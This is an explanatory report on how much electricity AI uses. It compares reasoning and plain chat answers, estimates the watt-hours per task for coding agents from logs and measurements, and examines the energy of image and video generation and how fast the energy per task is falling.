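| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 50 | 7,627 | 153 | 1,500 |
| gemma-3-4b-pt | 34.4 | 11,811 | 343 | 3,400 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 4.2 | 1,479 | 352 | 3,500 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.4 | 9,462 | 514 | 5,100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.4 | 12,791 | 697 | 7,000 |

Ordinary answers of ten tokens imply reasoning answers of a few hundred to 7,000 tokens, which is a normal range. If the ordinary answers had been 300 tokens long, SmolLM3-3B would have had to write over 200,000 tokens per query. The ten-token baseline is therefore very likely right, even for the December tests.

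On this reading, the DeepSeek model's reasoning answer was about 1,500 tokens long. That is five times the length of a 300-token chat reply, so comparing the two would have given a ratio of around 5, not 152. The IEA's 0.05 Wh would also not be a plausible value for a chat answer from this model. It matches batched tests of similar models by coincidence, because generating ten tokens for one user at a time can use as much energy as generating 300 in a large batch. This reading does not explain why some older 70-billion-parameter models scored much higher, since the ten-token setting should have applied to them too.

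The prompts also make the baseline unusual. The text-generation test draws them equally from WikiText (encyclopedia text), OSCAR (web text) and UltraChat, so many are passages for the model to continue rather than questions from a user.

Without batching, the server handles one request at a time, so no other requests share the electricity used to generate each output token. Each output token therefore uses a lot of electricity compared with reading the prompt, which raises the ratio when one answer has ten tokens and the other has 1,500. But the lack of batching also lowers the ratio, because it avoids the crowded memory that makes long answers use more electricity per token.

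Finally, the IEA's example is a single model. Its ratio is lower than those of four of the five small models in the table but much higher than the benchmark's reported average of 30. All six models in the table exceed that average, which suggests that the average was calculated by comparing reasoning models as a group with all other models. Some large models without reasoning have high scores, which would raise the baseline for that comparison.

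### What products do to limit the cost

Companies have a financial reason to avoid unnecessary reasoning, and most now offer some control over it. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, OpenAI's reasoning models have effort settings from "none" to "max", and the company bills reasoning tokens as output. GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, depending on how complex the request is and which tools it needs. Google's Gemini 2.5 lets developers set a budget for thinking.

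These settings are not a reliable guide to energy use. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five commercial models at their providers' lightweight reasoning settings and found that the number of reasoning tokens per request differed greatly between providers. Gemini 3 Flash still did a very small amount of reasoning at its lowest setting.

The Microsoft researchers estimate that letting users or software switch reasoning off can cut the energy of a query by a factor of five or more, and that shortening the reasoning can remove up to 40% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Yang and Armour's results suggest that switching reasoning off would do little harm on many tasks. Reasoning raised the average test score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, and eight of the 44 pairs scored worse with it, partly because answers ran into the length limit. In each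 of the three size classes they tested, at least one model without reasoning came within five points of the best score while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy.

Reasoning can be worth the extra electricity for harder questions. *Exstill* cites a four-billion-parameter Qwen model whose score on graduate-level science rose from 41.7 to 55.9 with reasoning on. A router saves energy without losing much quality only if it can separate hard questions from easy ones before the model starts to answer.

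Default settings may affect electricity use as much as the controls do. Many open-weight models reason by default, often at the highest setting. The IEA expects competition and users' expectations to keep favouring models that are more capable than a task needs. None of the savings above was measured on a commercial assistant at different effort levels, so it is unclear how much electricity these controls save in practice.

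## How much does a task given to an AI agent use?

An agent that does a coding task with a large commercial model probably uses tens to hundreds of watt-hours. The IEA estimates 50 Wh, and Bahi uses a reference value of 150 Wh, about 440 times the electricity used for a short chat answer. Both figures are calculations, and Bahi found no AI company that had published measurements of its own agents. Researchers have measured the electricity use of agents that run on smaller open-weight models, and their results for one kind of task range from 3 to 830 Wh.

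### From request to result

An agent is a language model working in a loop with an ordinary program. The program sends the model the user's request, general instructions and a description of each available tool. The model returns a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program carries it out, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back for the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool request. Planning and checking happen in the same loop. The model writes a plan as text early on, and often checks its work by running a test and reading the result.

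*Electricity use of AI coding agents*, by the software developer Simon Couch (2026), describes this process in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before Couch typed anything, the context (all the text the model takes into account) held about 22,000 tokens, mostly tool descriptions. When he asked the agent to familiarise itself with a project, it listed a folder, searched for files, read the results and asked for more. He writes that a message like this sets off five or ten very large queries.

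Most of an agent's steps gather information or run commands. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, which also tested an agent on software bugs, shell commands made up 47% of tool calls, file reads 25%, text searches 12% and file edits only 7%.

### Why re-reading dominates the token count

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of context and makes 20 calls to the model. At each step the model writes 200 tokens and a tool returns 800, so the context grows by 1,000.

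| Tokens over 20 calls | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Context the model has already processed | 551,000 | 93% |
| New input | 39,000 | 7% |
| Output | 4,000 | 0.7% |
| **Total** | **594,000** | |

For *n* calls, a starting context of *C* tokens and growth of *g* tokens per step, the total input is:

Input tokens = *n* × *C* + *g* × *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

The last term grows with the square of the number of calls. Going from 20 calls to 40 multiplies the total input by 2.7, from 590,000 tokens to 1.58 million.

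Real use looks similar. Couch's median session had 24 requests and 592,439 tokens. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) cites production data from GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, where the median agent request has 68,000 tokens of context and 247 tokens of output. The model had already processed about 63,000 of those context tokens in earlier calls.

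A service can keep the key-value cache from one call to the next instead of processing the old text again, so the model processes only what is new. Providers bill the reused tokens as "cache reads", typically at 5–10% of the price of new input, but the charges can still add up. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) analysed two sets of agent logs and found that, as contexts grew longer, cache reads rose from 13% to 53% of the total cost in one set and from 30% to 73% in the other.

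Those are shares of the bill, and the shares of electricity could be quite different, because the GPU still has to read the cached tokens from memory each time it generates a new one.

### How the IEA arrives at 50 Wh

The IEA got its 50 Wh estimate by scaling the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's benchmark result by the number of tokens in a task of four to six calls. It doesn't give the token counts, so outsiders can only infer them from the results.

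An agent task that uses 50 Wh takes as much electricity as 6.6 single answers with reasoning on, at 7.6 Wh each. Spread over four to six calls, the task uses 8 to 12.5 Wh per call, somewhat more than one reasoning answer. If energy rises in proportion to output, the whole task involves about 10,000 output tokens, which is reasonable for a small job.

The figure of 1.14 Wh for an agent without reasoning is harder to believe. It is 23 times the benchmark's 0.05 Wh for a text answer, which was very likely only ten tokens long. If energy use is again assumed to be proportional to the number of tokens written, the agent would write about 230 tokens over the whole task, or 40 to 60 per call. That is enough to request a tool but leaves little room for a plan or code.

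The 50 Wh estimate leaves out several things that would raise it:

- The rest of the server, idle machines and cooling. Google's ratio of 1.72 would bring the total to 86 Wh, and Ritchie doubles it to 100 Wh.
- The tools themselves. Tests and searches run on ordinary processors, often while the GPUs wait.
- Long contexts. The benchmark's prompts are a few hundred tokens long, compared with tens of thousands in a typical Copilot request.
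- Tasks that need more than six calls.

A large error in the other direction raises the estimate, because the benchmark serves one query at a time and misses the savings from batching. Nobody has the data to say which error is larger. The IEA's advice to treat the value as an order-of-magnitude estimate seems about right.

### Estimates from two people's logs

Claude Code records how many tokens of each type every call uses, which is a much better measure of the work than an assumed number of calls. Converting those tokens to electricity use requires the energy per token, which Anthropic does not publish.

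Couch filled the gap with an estimate from Epoch AI, that a GPT-4o query with about 100,000 tokens of input and 530 of output uses 40 Wh. He then assumed that energy follows Anthropic's prices, under which an output token costs five times as much as a new input token. This gives:

Energy of new input = 40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) million tokens ≈ 390 Wh per million tokens

Output then comes to 1,950 Wh per million tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for cache reads and 25% more than the input price for storing new text in the cache, so Couch put these at 39 and 490 Wh per million tokens. With these factors, his median session used 41 Wh, or about 8 Wh for each of its five typed messages. He calls this "napkin math". He chose the 100,000-token case to be pessimistic, and starting from Epoch AI's 10,000-token case would have halved the factors.

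Couch also compared his result with Anthropic's size. His usage came to about 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, the company's roughly $10 billion of annual revenue would imply an average of 85 MW for inference. Josh You of Epoch AI had suggested that Anthropic used more than 80 MW. If that is right, Couch's factors are probably not far too high, but they could be too low, since 80 MW is a minimum.

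Zeke Hausfather, who works at the payments company Stripe, analysed eight weeks of his own use of AI agents in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to over 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Cache reads were 96% of the tokens, and output was 0.4%. He took his energy factors from a framework for corporate emissions accounting by the company Watershed, and assumed that a cache read uses 10% as much energy as new input. He estimated a total of about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. Bahi takes the reference value for a delegated task from this single estimate.

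Hausfather's estimate for a median session is about 600 Wh, nearly fifteen times Couch's 41 Wh. The difference comes from how much work they gave their agents, since both made the same 10% assumption about the uncertain energy of cache reads. Hausfather was running large data analyses, in which the main agent often started further agents to work on parts of the job. His median session processed around ten million tokens, 17 times as many as Couch's, with over a hundred calls instead of 24 and roughly four times as much text per call. Per million tokens, the two estimates are close, at 60 Wh for Hausfather and 69 Wh for Couch.

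A "session" is therefore a poor unit, and a "prompt" is only slightly better. Watershed's estimate, quoted in The Climate Brink, is 50 to 500 Wh for a workflow of 5 to 50 calls, or about 10 Wh per call. Hausfather's average is 12 Wh per call, while Couch's median session, which had far shorter contexts, works out at 1.7 Wh per call.

### The unknown energy of cached context

Cache reads explain most of the range around each estimate. When Hausfather varied the energy of a cache read from 1% to 25% of that of new input, his total rose from 70 to 330 kWh, or about 11 kWh per percentage point. This implies that he used around 350 Wh per million tokens of new input, close to Couch's 390, and that cache reads make up nearly two-thirds of his central estimate.

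The best measurements come from Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*. They ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other issues from open-source Python projects, and recorded the GPU energy of each model call. They used a regression to estimate how much each type of token contributed to the energy use. The table converts their results to watt-hours.

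| Source | Model and GPU | New input (Wh per million tokens) | Cache read (Wh per million tokens) | Output (Wh per million tokens) | Cache read relative to new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, assumed | Claude | 390 | 39 | 1,950 | 10% |
| Cho and colleagues, measured | Qwen3.6-27B, B200 | 9.4 | 0.57 | 976 | 6% |
| Cho and colleagues, measured | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, B200 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 183 | 8% |
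| Cho and colleagues, measured | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, A100 | 8.5 | 0.38 | 269 | 4% |

On these numbers, the 10% assumption is slightly too high. Replacing it with 4–8% would lower Hausfather's 150 Wh per task to between 95 and 130 Wh. The assumption that an output token uses five times as much energy as a new input token is much further off, as the actual ratio was between 32 and 103. In a typical run with the 27-billion-parameter model, output therefore accounted for about 85% of the GPU energy and cache reads for less than a tenth. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that writing output dominates an agent's work when caching is effective.

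Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result. They fitted a formula to measurements of 13 models on H100 GPUs and applied it to the median Copilot request, assuming that Llama 3.1 8B handles it.

| Part of the work | Without caching (joules) | With caching (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Processing new input | 1,208 | 89 |
| Reading the stored context while writing | 574 | 574 |
| Other work to write the output | 6 | 6 |
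| **Total** | **1,788** | **669** |

Caching removes 93% of the energy for processing input, but the request still uses 4.8 times as much energy as one whose only context is the 5,000 new tokens. Reading the stored context takes 86% of the remaining energy. Here a cached token uses about a third as much energy as a new one, a ratio above Hausfather's upper bound. Applying that ratio to his logs would raise his estimate to around 360 Wh per task.

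Batching probably explains much of the disagreement. Requests in a batch share the energy used to read the model's parameters, but each request's context has to be read separately, so contexts account for more of the total on a busy GPU. Cho and colleagues measured 3.5 joules per output token with the 27-billion-parameter model, over ten times what the Michigan group found for a slightly larger Qwen model in a batch of 128 on the same type of GPU. Cho and colleagues' GPUs were probably serving few requests at a time.

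Commercial servers are busy, so their cache reads may matter more than they did in Cho's measurements. But the formula covers only models that fit on one GPU and use all their parameters for every token, whereas many recent models use only some. Energy use also depends heavily on how compactly a model stores its context. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that one common technique, which shares stored keys and values between parts of the network, can cut energy per token by up to a factor of three. Only the providers know how their models store context.

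### Agents on the meter

Three studies from 2026 measured how much energy AI agents used on whole tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task requires the agent to write a fix that passes the project's tests.

| Study | Model | Hardware | What the figure counts | Energy per task (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One B200 | GPU, above idle power | 2.9 |
| *AgentStop* (2026) | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Consumer device | Processor and GPU, failed runs | 3.0 |
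| Cho and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | One B200 | GPU, above idle power | 16 |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | Qwen3.8-27B | Two RTX PRO 6000s | Whole server | 830 |

The two lowest values are for models that use only about three billion parameters for each token. The two highest values differ by a factor of 52, although both are for models of the same size as each other on the same benchmark. The higher one, 830 Wh, counts the whole server, but this explains less than a factor of two because the GPUs alone used about 460 Wh. The agent in that study also wrote over three times as many tokens. The remaining factor of roughly nine is a difference in GPU energy per output token.

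The 830 Wh figure is for a private server with a single user, which ran one agent at a time for about 35 minutes per task and drew 1,406 watts on average. When the agent used a tool, the power of the two GPUs fell from about 800 to 150 watts, but the processors stayed busy and the GPUs had no other users' requests to process. The server used 63 times as much electricity per output token when running the agent as when handling many chat requests at once. At the chat rate, the task would have used about 13 Wh. An agent's long contexts would make that rate hard to reach, but a shared service should come much closer to it than a private server does.

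These measurements also allow a rough test of the factors behind the log estimates. Couch's factors give 170 Wh for the tokens in Cho's run with the 27-billion-parameter model, whereas the researchers measured 16 Wh. Including the rest of the data centre would raise the measured figure to about 27 Wh. Claude Opus, the model Couch mostly used, is presumably much larger, which could account for the remaining sixfold difference. The log estimates could also be several times too high.

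Using more agents can increase the energy a task takes. HyperAgent, a system that Cho and colleagues tested, divides the work among several specialised agents. It used 34 Wh per task, about twice as much as the single agent, although it processed 40% fewer tokens. The extra energy went into generating output, because the agents repeatedly looked up the same files and wrote out their findings for each other. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) also found that adding agents could raise the energy per solved task without solving more tasks.

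Failed attempts use electricity too. The agent in *AgentStop* solved 18.8% of its tasks, and a run could take 50 to 60 model calls. If successful and failed runs used the same amount of energy, each solved task would require about 16 Wh with failed runs included, rather than 3 Wh. None of the estimates for commercial agents adjusts for failed attempts.

*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a literature review from November 2026, describes the energy consumption of agentic AI as "largely unexplored" and warns that measuring only the main model call may understate it.

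### Work without a waiting user

A chatbot is idle until its user sends a message, but the IEA says agents can "decouple compute demand from direct human attention". The number of tasks then depends less on how many hours people spend at a keyboard than on how much work they are willing to delegate and pay for.

Ritchie's example of a heavy user is someone who gives an agent four tasks an hour over a six-hour working day. At 100 Wh per task, that uses 2.4 kWh, about as much as one cycle of a tumble dryer. At the same pace around the clock, the agent would use 9.6 kWh a day. Judging by Hausfather's logs, daily use that high is possible but not yet routine, even for an enthusiast. He averaged 3.0 kWh a day, and his heaviest day reached about 11 kWh, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geospatial analysis.

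A task could also use somewhat less energy when no user is waiting for the reply. An overnight job can run more slowly, so a provider could process it in a larger batch if the long contexts still fit in the GPUs' memory.

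## How much do images and video use?

Generating one image with an open-weight model takes about 1 Wh, a few times as much as a short text answer. A five-second video clip takes from 4 to more than 400 Wh, even when researchers run every model on the same type of chip. Resolution, the number of frames and the design of the model explain most of that range, and the number of parameters often matters less. All these figures are for models that anyone can download, because no company has published measurements for a leading commercial video service.

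### How diffusion works

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each denoising step, guided by the user's prompt. Image models typically take 20 to 50 steps.

A language model adds one token at a time to its answer, whereas a diffusion model reworks the whole image or clip at every step. The settings therefore fix the diffusion model's energy use before generation starts. According to the Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), the complexity of the scene doesn't affect how much electricity a given model uses, so a video of a car chase takes as much as one of a still lake at the same settings.

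Diffusion also keeps a GPU busier than text generation does. The main limit for text is how fast the GPU can read from memory, whereas for video it is how fast the GPU can do arithmetic. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025) found that generating a single clip kept an H100 close to its maximum power of 700 watts. Batching therefore saves much less energy for video than for text, so tests that generate one clip at a time should be a better guide to commercial services than the equivalent tests for text.

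### Why longer and sharper clips need so much more

Delavande and colleagues derived a formula for the computation in one model, Alibaba's WAN2.1-T2V-1.3B, and checked the formula against measurements. They chose this model because it was then the most downloaded text-to-video model on Hugging Face.

The model compresses a clip into a grid of tokens, each covering a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over about four frames:

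Tokens = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

A clip of 81 frames at 720 × 1,280 pixels, which lasts 5.4 seconds at 15 frames per second, comes to 76,500 tokens. At every step, the network relates each token to every other token, and that work grows with the square of the number of tokens. The rest of the work grows only in proportion. With this model's dimensions, the main terms of the formula reduce to:

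Operations per layer ≈ 29 × tokens × *d*² + 4 × tokens² × *d*

Here *d* is the width of the network, 2,048. For the 5.4-second clip, the squared term accounts for 84% of the computation. The model has 32 layers and takes 50 steps, and it runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, to strengthen the prompt's influence. The total is about 180 quadrillion operations. The GPU sustained 46% of its theoretical peak speed, so the clip should take 406 seconds and, at 700 watts, use 79 Wh. The researchers measured 410 seconds and 78.8 Wh.

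The formula matches the measurements closely partly because the researchers fitted the 46% to them. But the same value worked across a wide range of settings, with an average error for energy of 12% when they varied the resolution, 7% for the number of frames and 2% for the number of steps.

The table applies the simplified formula to some changes a user might make.

| Clip | Tokens | GPU energy (Wh) | Relative to the original |
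|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 81 frames, 720 × 1,280, 50 steps | 76,500 | 79 | 1 |
| Half the steps | 76,500 | 39 | 0.5 |
| Twice as long | 149,400 | 277 | 3.5 |
| 1,080 × 1,920 | 172,125 | 364 | 4.6 |
| Twice the height and twice the width | 306,000 | 1,110 | 14 |

Delavande and colleagues round these effects to a fourfold increase for doubling any one dimension and a 16-fold increase for doubling both height and width. The results here are slightly lower because part of the work doesn't grow quadratically. The figure for the longer clip is an extrapolation, since their tests stopped at 100 frames. Making two separate 5.4-second clips would use 158 Wh, compared with 277 Wh for one 10.8-second clip, but the second clip would have to match the first.

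The squared term is also why video uses so much more electricity than images. A still image at 720 × 1,280 would have about 3,600 tokens in this model. The clip has 21 times as many tokens but needs roughly 100 times as much computation.

Other models may scale less steeply. Some relate each token only to its neighbours, which weakens or removes the quadratic growth.

### Images

The most detailed figures for a single image come from MIT Technology Review's May 2025 analysis. Masley quotes them at length in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a two-billion-parameter model, used 1,141 joules of GPU energy to generate an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The magazine doubled that to account for the rest of the data centre, giving 0.63 Wh. As expected, doubling the number of steps to 50 nearly doubled the total, to 1.22 Wh.

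Bahi's reference value for an image is also 1.2 Wh, with a range of 0.63 to 13 Wh. It is the median of only three estimates and appears to be the magazine's 50-step figure. An earlier study (Luccioni and others, 2024) found an average of 2.9 Wh.

The IEA says a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a text query. That fits the older average of about 3 Wh per image, compared with 0.3 Wh for a text query. An image that takes 1.2 Wh uses four times as much as the query. Both multiples can be right because image models differ so much. Chung and colleagues found a 20-fold range in energy use among image models with 0.6 billion to 12 billion parameters. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it took 50 steps instead of 28.

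Reading images and video also takes extra energy, because the models first have to convert them into tokens. Chung and colleagues found that language models used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token when given images along with text as when given text alone, and 1.3 to 15 times as much when given video. In a small model, the ordinary processors that prepared the video could not keep up, so the GPU was partly idle.

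### Video measurements

The table lists the main measurements. Delavande and colleagues used one H100 and counted the electricity used by the GPU, processor and memory, while Chung and colleagues used B200s and counted only the GPUs' use. The last column divides each value by 0.3 Wh, the electricity used by a typical text query.

| Model | Source | Clip | Energy (Wh) | Multiple of a text query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
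| AnimateDiff | Delavande and colleagues | 1.6 s, 512 × 512 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| LTX-Video | Delavande and colleagues | 5.0 s, 512 × 704 | 3.7 | 12 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Delavande and colleagues | 6.1 s, 480 × 720 | 25 | 84 |
| Mochi 1 | Delavande and colleagues | 2.8 s, 480 × 848 | 52 | 170 |
| WAN2.1, 1.3B | Delavande and colleagues | 5.4 s, 720 × 1,280 | 90 | 300 |
| HunyuanVideo | Chung and colleagues | 129 frames, 720p | 322 | 1,070 |
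| WAN2.1, 14B | Delavande and colleagues | 5.4 s, 720 × 1,280 | 415 | 1,400 |
| CogVideoX, newer version | MIT Technology Review | 5 s, 16 frames per second | 944 | 3,100 |

AnimateDiff, which makes a very short clip in four steps, uses less electricity than a text query. LTX-Video has 13 billion parameters, ten times as many as the smaller WAN model, but uses only 4% as much energy. Its smaller frames and its use of 40 steps instead of 50 explain only part of the gap, so the rest must come from the model's design.

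Chung and colleagues found that generating a video used between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules (7 to 322 Wh), with HunyuanVideo at the top of the range. That is roughly 10 to 100 times what they found for images. At matched speeds, the newer B200 chip used a median of only 4% less energy per video than the H100, compared with 35% less for language models.

We can compare the two studies' results for the larger WAN model. Chung and colleagues found that HunyuanVideo used four times as much energy as this model, so the WAN model used about 80 Wh for frames of 480 × 832 pixels. Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh of GPU energy at 720 × 1,280, which is 4.5 times as much. Their frames had 2.3 times as many pixels, so the increase would be 5.3-fold if energy grew with the square of the pixel count. If both groups used similar numbers of frames and steps, their results agree well.

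### Is 944 Wh too high?

The influential 944 Wh figure is probably too high for the clip it describes. According to the passages Masley quotes, an older version of CogVideoX used about 30 Wh to make a grainy clip at eight frames per second. The newer version used more than 30 times as much to make a five-second clip at 16 frames per second.

MIT Technology Review again doubled the GPU's energy, which was about 472 Wh. Chung and colleagues tested CogVideoX 1.5 5B, which is probably the same model, and it used at most 322 Wh, the top of their range. Doubling also seems excessive for video. In tests by Delavande and colleagues, the processor and memory added only 15% to the GPU energy of the larger WAN model. Adding Bahi's 13% for cooling and other overhead gives a multiplier of 1.3, which would bring the magazine's measurement to about 615 Wh and the upper limit from Chung and colleagues to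 about 420 Wh. Idle machines would add to both figures.

Masley reports that many readers doubted the figure, but doesn't give their reasons. He mainly objects to how the magazine used it. The magazine's example of a day's AI use combined 15 questions, ten images and three short videos, for a total of 2.9 kWh. The article did not point out that the videos accounted for 98% of that. Even if each video used 420 Wh, they would still account for 97%.

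### Typical values

Several organisations have given a single figure for a short video clip, and most of these figures fall between 90 and 200 Wh. Some are based on the same measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

In its June 2026 report, the Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy, assumes that generating a 5.4-second clip uses 90 Wh, a figure taken from Delavande and colleagues' result for the smaller WAN model. The consultancy itself estimates lifecycle emissions of 49 to 88 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per clip at 720p on the US grid. At the report's grid average of 410 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for generating the clip accounts for about 37 grams. Most of the rest is a share of the emissions from training the model and manufacturing the hardware. The range is wide mainly because there is no agreed way to divide up the training emissions.

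Bahi's reference value is 124 Wh, with a range of 4.3 to 944 Wh. It is the median of three estimates. The lowest is for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the highest is the magazine's. The middle one appears to be for the larger WAN model, from a blog post that Delavande and colleagues published two months before their paper. The paper's figure for that model is 415 Wh. Using it, with the same allowance for overhead, would raise the reference value to about 470 Wh.

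The head of China's National Energy Administration said in June 2026 that a five-second high-definition AI video uses as much electricity as fully charging ten phones. 快科技's *AI到底有多饥渴* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives no method for the comparison. A phone battery typically holds 15 to 20 Wh, so the comparison implies 150 to 200 Wh per video.

In its first report on AI, the IEA (2025) reportedly estimated that a six-second video clip used about 115 Wh. Its 2026 report gives only a multiple, hundreds to thousands of times the energy of a text query. This is harder to check than the old figure and changes whenever the energy of a text query does.

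### Does video use hundreds or thousands of times more?

A five-second clip at 720p can fairly be said to use hundreds of times as much electricity as a text query. The smaller WAN model used 300 times as much, the IEA's 115 Wh would be about 380 times, and Bahi's reference value is about 410 times. Reaching thousands takes a large model at high resolution, and the only measurement in the table above 2,000 times is the doubtful 944 Wh. LTX-Video and CogVideoX-5B used only tens of times as much, which is below the IEA's range.

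Longer clips would easily use thousands of times as much electricity as a text query. By the formula above, a clip of about 11 seconds from the smaller WAN model would use over 900 times as much, counting only the GPU, and the larger model would use several times more.

The choice of text query matters just as much. Delavande and colleagues write that a short video uses 2,000 times as much energy as generating text, a ratio they get by dividing 90 Wh for the video by 0.047 Wh for the text. The text figure comes from the 2024 study by Luccioni and others, which Bahi lists as a test of ten-token answers. Compared with a longer, ordinary chat answer, the same video uses 300 times as much energy. The IEA's 0.05 Wh for a medium-sized model has the same weakness, and dividing by it would make almost any 720p clip appear to use thousands of times as much energy as text.

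### Commercial services

None of these measurements covers a leading commercial system such as Google's Veo. Bahi found no provider that had published such a measurement by October 2026. The Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers for data or methods and received no substantive response. It suggests that companies may hesitate partly because there is no agreed method, so any figure they publish could be compared unfairly.

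The open-model results could underestimate or overestimate the energy use of commercial services. Commercial models may be larger and work at higher resolution, and some also generate sound, whose energy use nobody has measured. But their operators have good reason to optimise them. The software that Delavande and colleagues tested lacked two known improvements for WAN2.1. Reusing results that barely change between steps can cut the work by a factor of up to 1.62, and lower numerical precision can make it about 1.27 times as fast. Together, they would halve the energy use if the savings combined fully.

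Data on how many videos people make is also scarce. Google said in 2025 that users of Veo 3 had made over 40 million videos in seven weeks. Generating 40 million videos would have used about 5 GWh at Bahi's reference value, but the total could be anywhere from 0.2 to 38 GWh across his range.

The number of clips generated for a finished video can matter more than the energy each one uses. The creators of Coca-Cola's one-minute holiday advertisement for 2025 said it took 70,000 generated clips. That is more than 1,000 for each clip used, even if the advertisement cut to a new one every second. The Carbon Trust cites an estimate of 70 MWh for the whole project, which works out at 1 kWh per clip. At 90 Wh per clip, the total would be 6.3 MWh.

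## How fast is the energy per task falling?

The energy needed for a fixed AI task, such as answering the same question equally well, has probably fallen about fourfold a year recently. The IEA puts the fall at tenfold or more. Some services and some hard tasks have improved that fast, but the evidence does not support tenfold as a minimum for AI in general. The tasks people use AI for are also changing, and running the most capable models has become more expensive.

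### The evidence behind the tenfold claim

The IEA does not show how it arrived at the tenfold figure, but it gives three relevant figures in its chapter on efficiency. The computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved roughly every eight months. Leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30–40% a year over the past decade, though the gains are slowing. The median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier.

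The first two figures describe broad trends. Halving every eight months means a yearly factor of 2^(12 ÷ 8), or 2.8. Multiplying that by 1.3 to 1.4 for better chips gives 3.7 to 4.0. To reach tenfold, better serving and smaller models would have to add another factor of 2.5 to 2.7 every year. The first figure already includes part of the gain from smaller models, which makes tenfold harder to reach.

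The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They used over 200 test results for models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how long newer methods took to halve the computing needed to predict text equally well. Their central estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

However, Ho and colleagues measured the computation used to train models, not to run them. Training computation is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, whereas the computation for an answer depends mainly on the parameters. If developers cut parameters and text in equal proportion, a 2.8-fold saving in training computation makes the model only 1.7 times smaller. They can save more than 1.7-fold when running the model if they train a smaller one for longer.

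| Assumption about software progress | Yearly software factor | Combined with better chips | Extra factor needed for tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8 | 3.7–4.0 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Fast end of the interval, 4.5 months | 6.3 | 8.3–8.9 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Slow end of the interval, 14.3 months | 1.8 | 2.3–2.5 | 4.0–4.3 |
| Halving every 8 months, but only the smaller model saves energy in use | 1.7 | 2.2–2.4 | 4.2–4.6 |

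The trend may also be less steady than a single rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's share at only about 20%. If the higher estimate is right, much of the historical rate came from one change that developers cannot repeat every year.

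### Google's 33-fold fall

Of the three figures, only Google's is for energy per prompt, and it shows a fall of far more than tenfold. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. Multiplied together, these give 32, which is nearly the whole fall. The IEA credits "advances in model architecture and hardware", but Google attributes the fall to software and gives no separate factor for new chips.

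The starting point was unusually high. Working back from 0.24 Wh gives about 7.9 Wh for the median prompt in May 2024. That is more than twice the 2023 estimate for ChatGPT, which was itself too high, and about 26 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, a model released that month. Google may have been catching up with more efficient services. If so, a company that started at 0.3 Wh could not have made the same reduction.

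Google's median can also exaggerate a change, because it is the average energy per prompt for whichever model serves the middle prompt. It can therefore jump when Google moves prompts between models. Suppose a heavy model uses 5 Wh per prompt and a light one uses 0.2 Wh. If the heavy model's share of prompts falls from 55% to 45%, the median drops from 5 to 0.2 Wh, a 25-fold fall, while the mean drops from 2.84 to 2.36 Wh, or 17%. Google has not published the shares, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from moving prompts between models.

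The task also did not stay fixed. People may have asked different questions in 2025, and the answers may have been longer or shorter. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* says that the company's answers got better over the same period. If so, the figure understates the gain for equal quality. Even so, one company's text prompts in one year are weak evidence for a rate meant to cover AI tasks in general.

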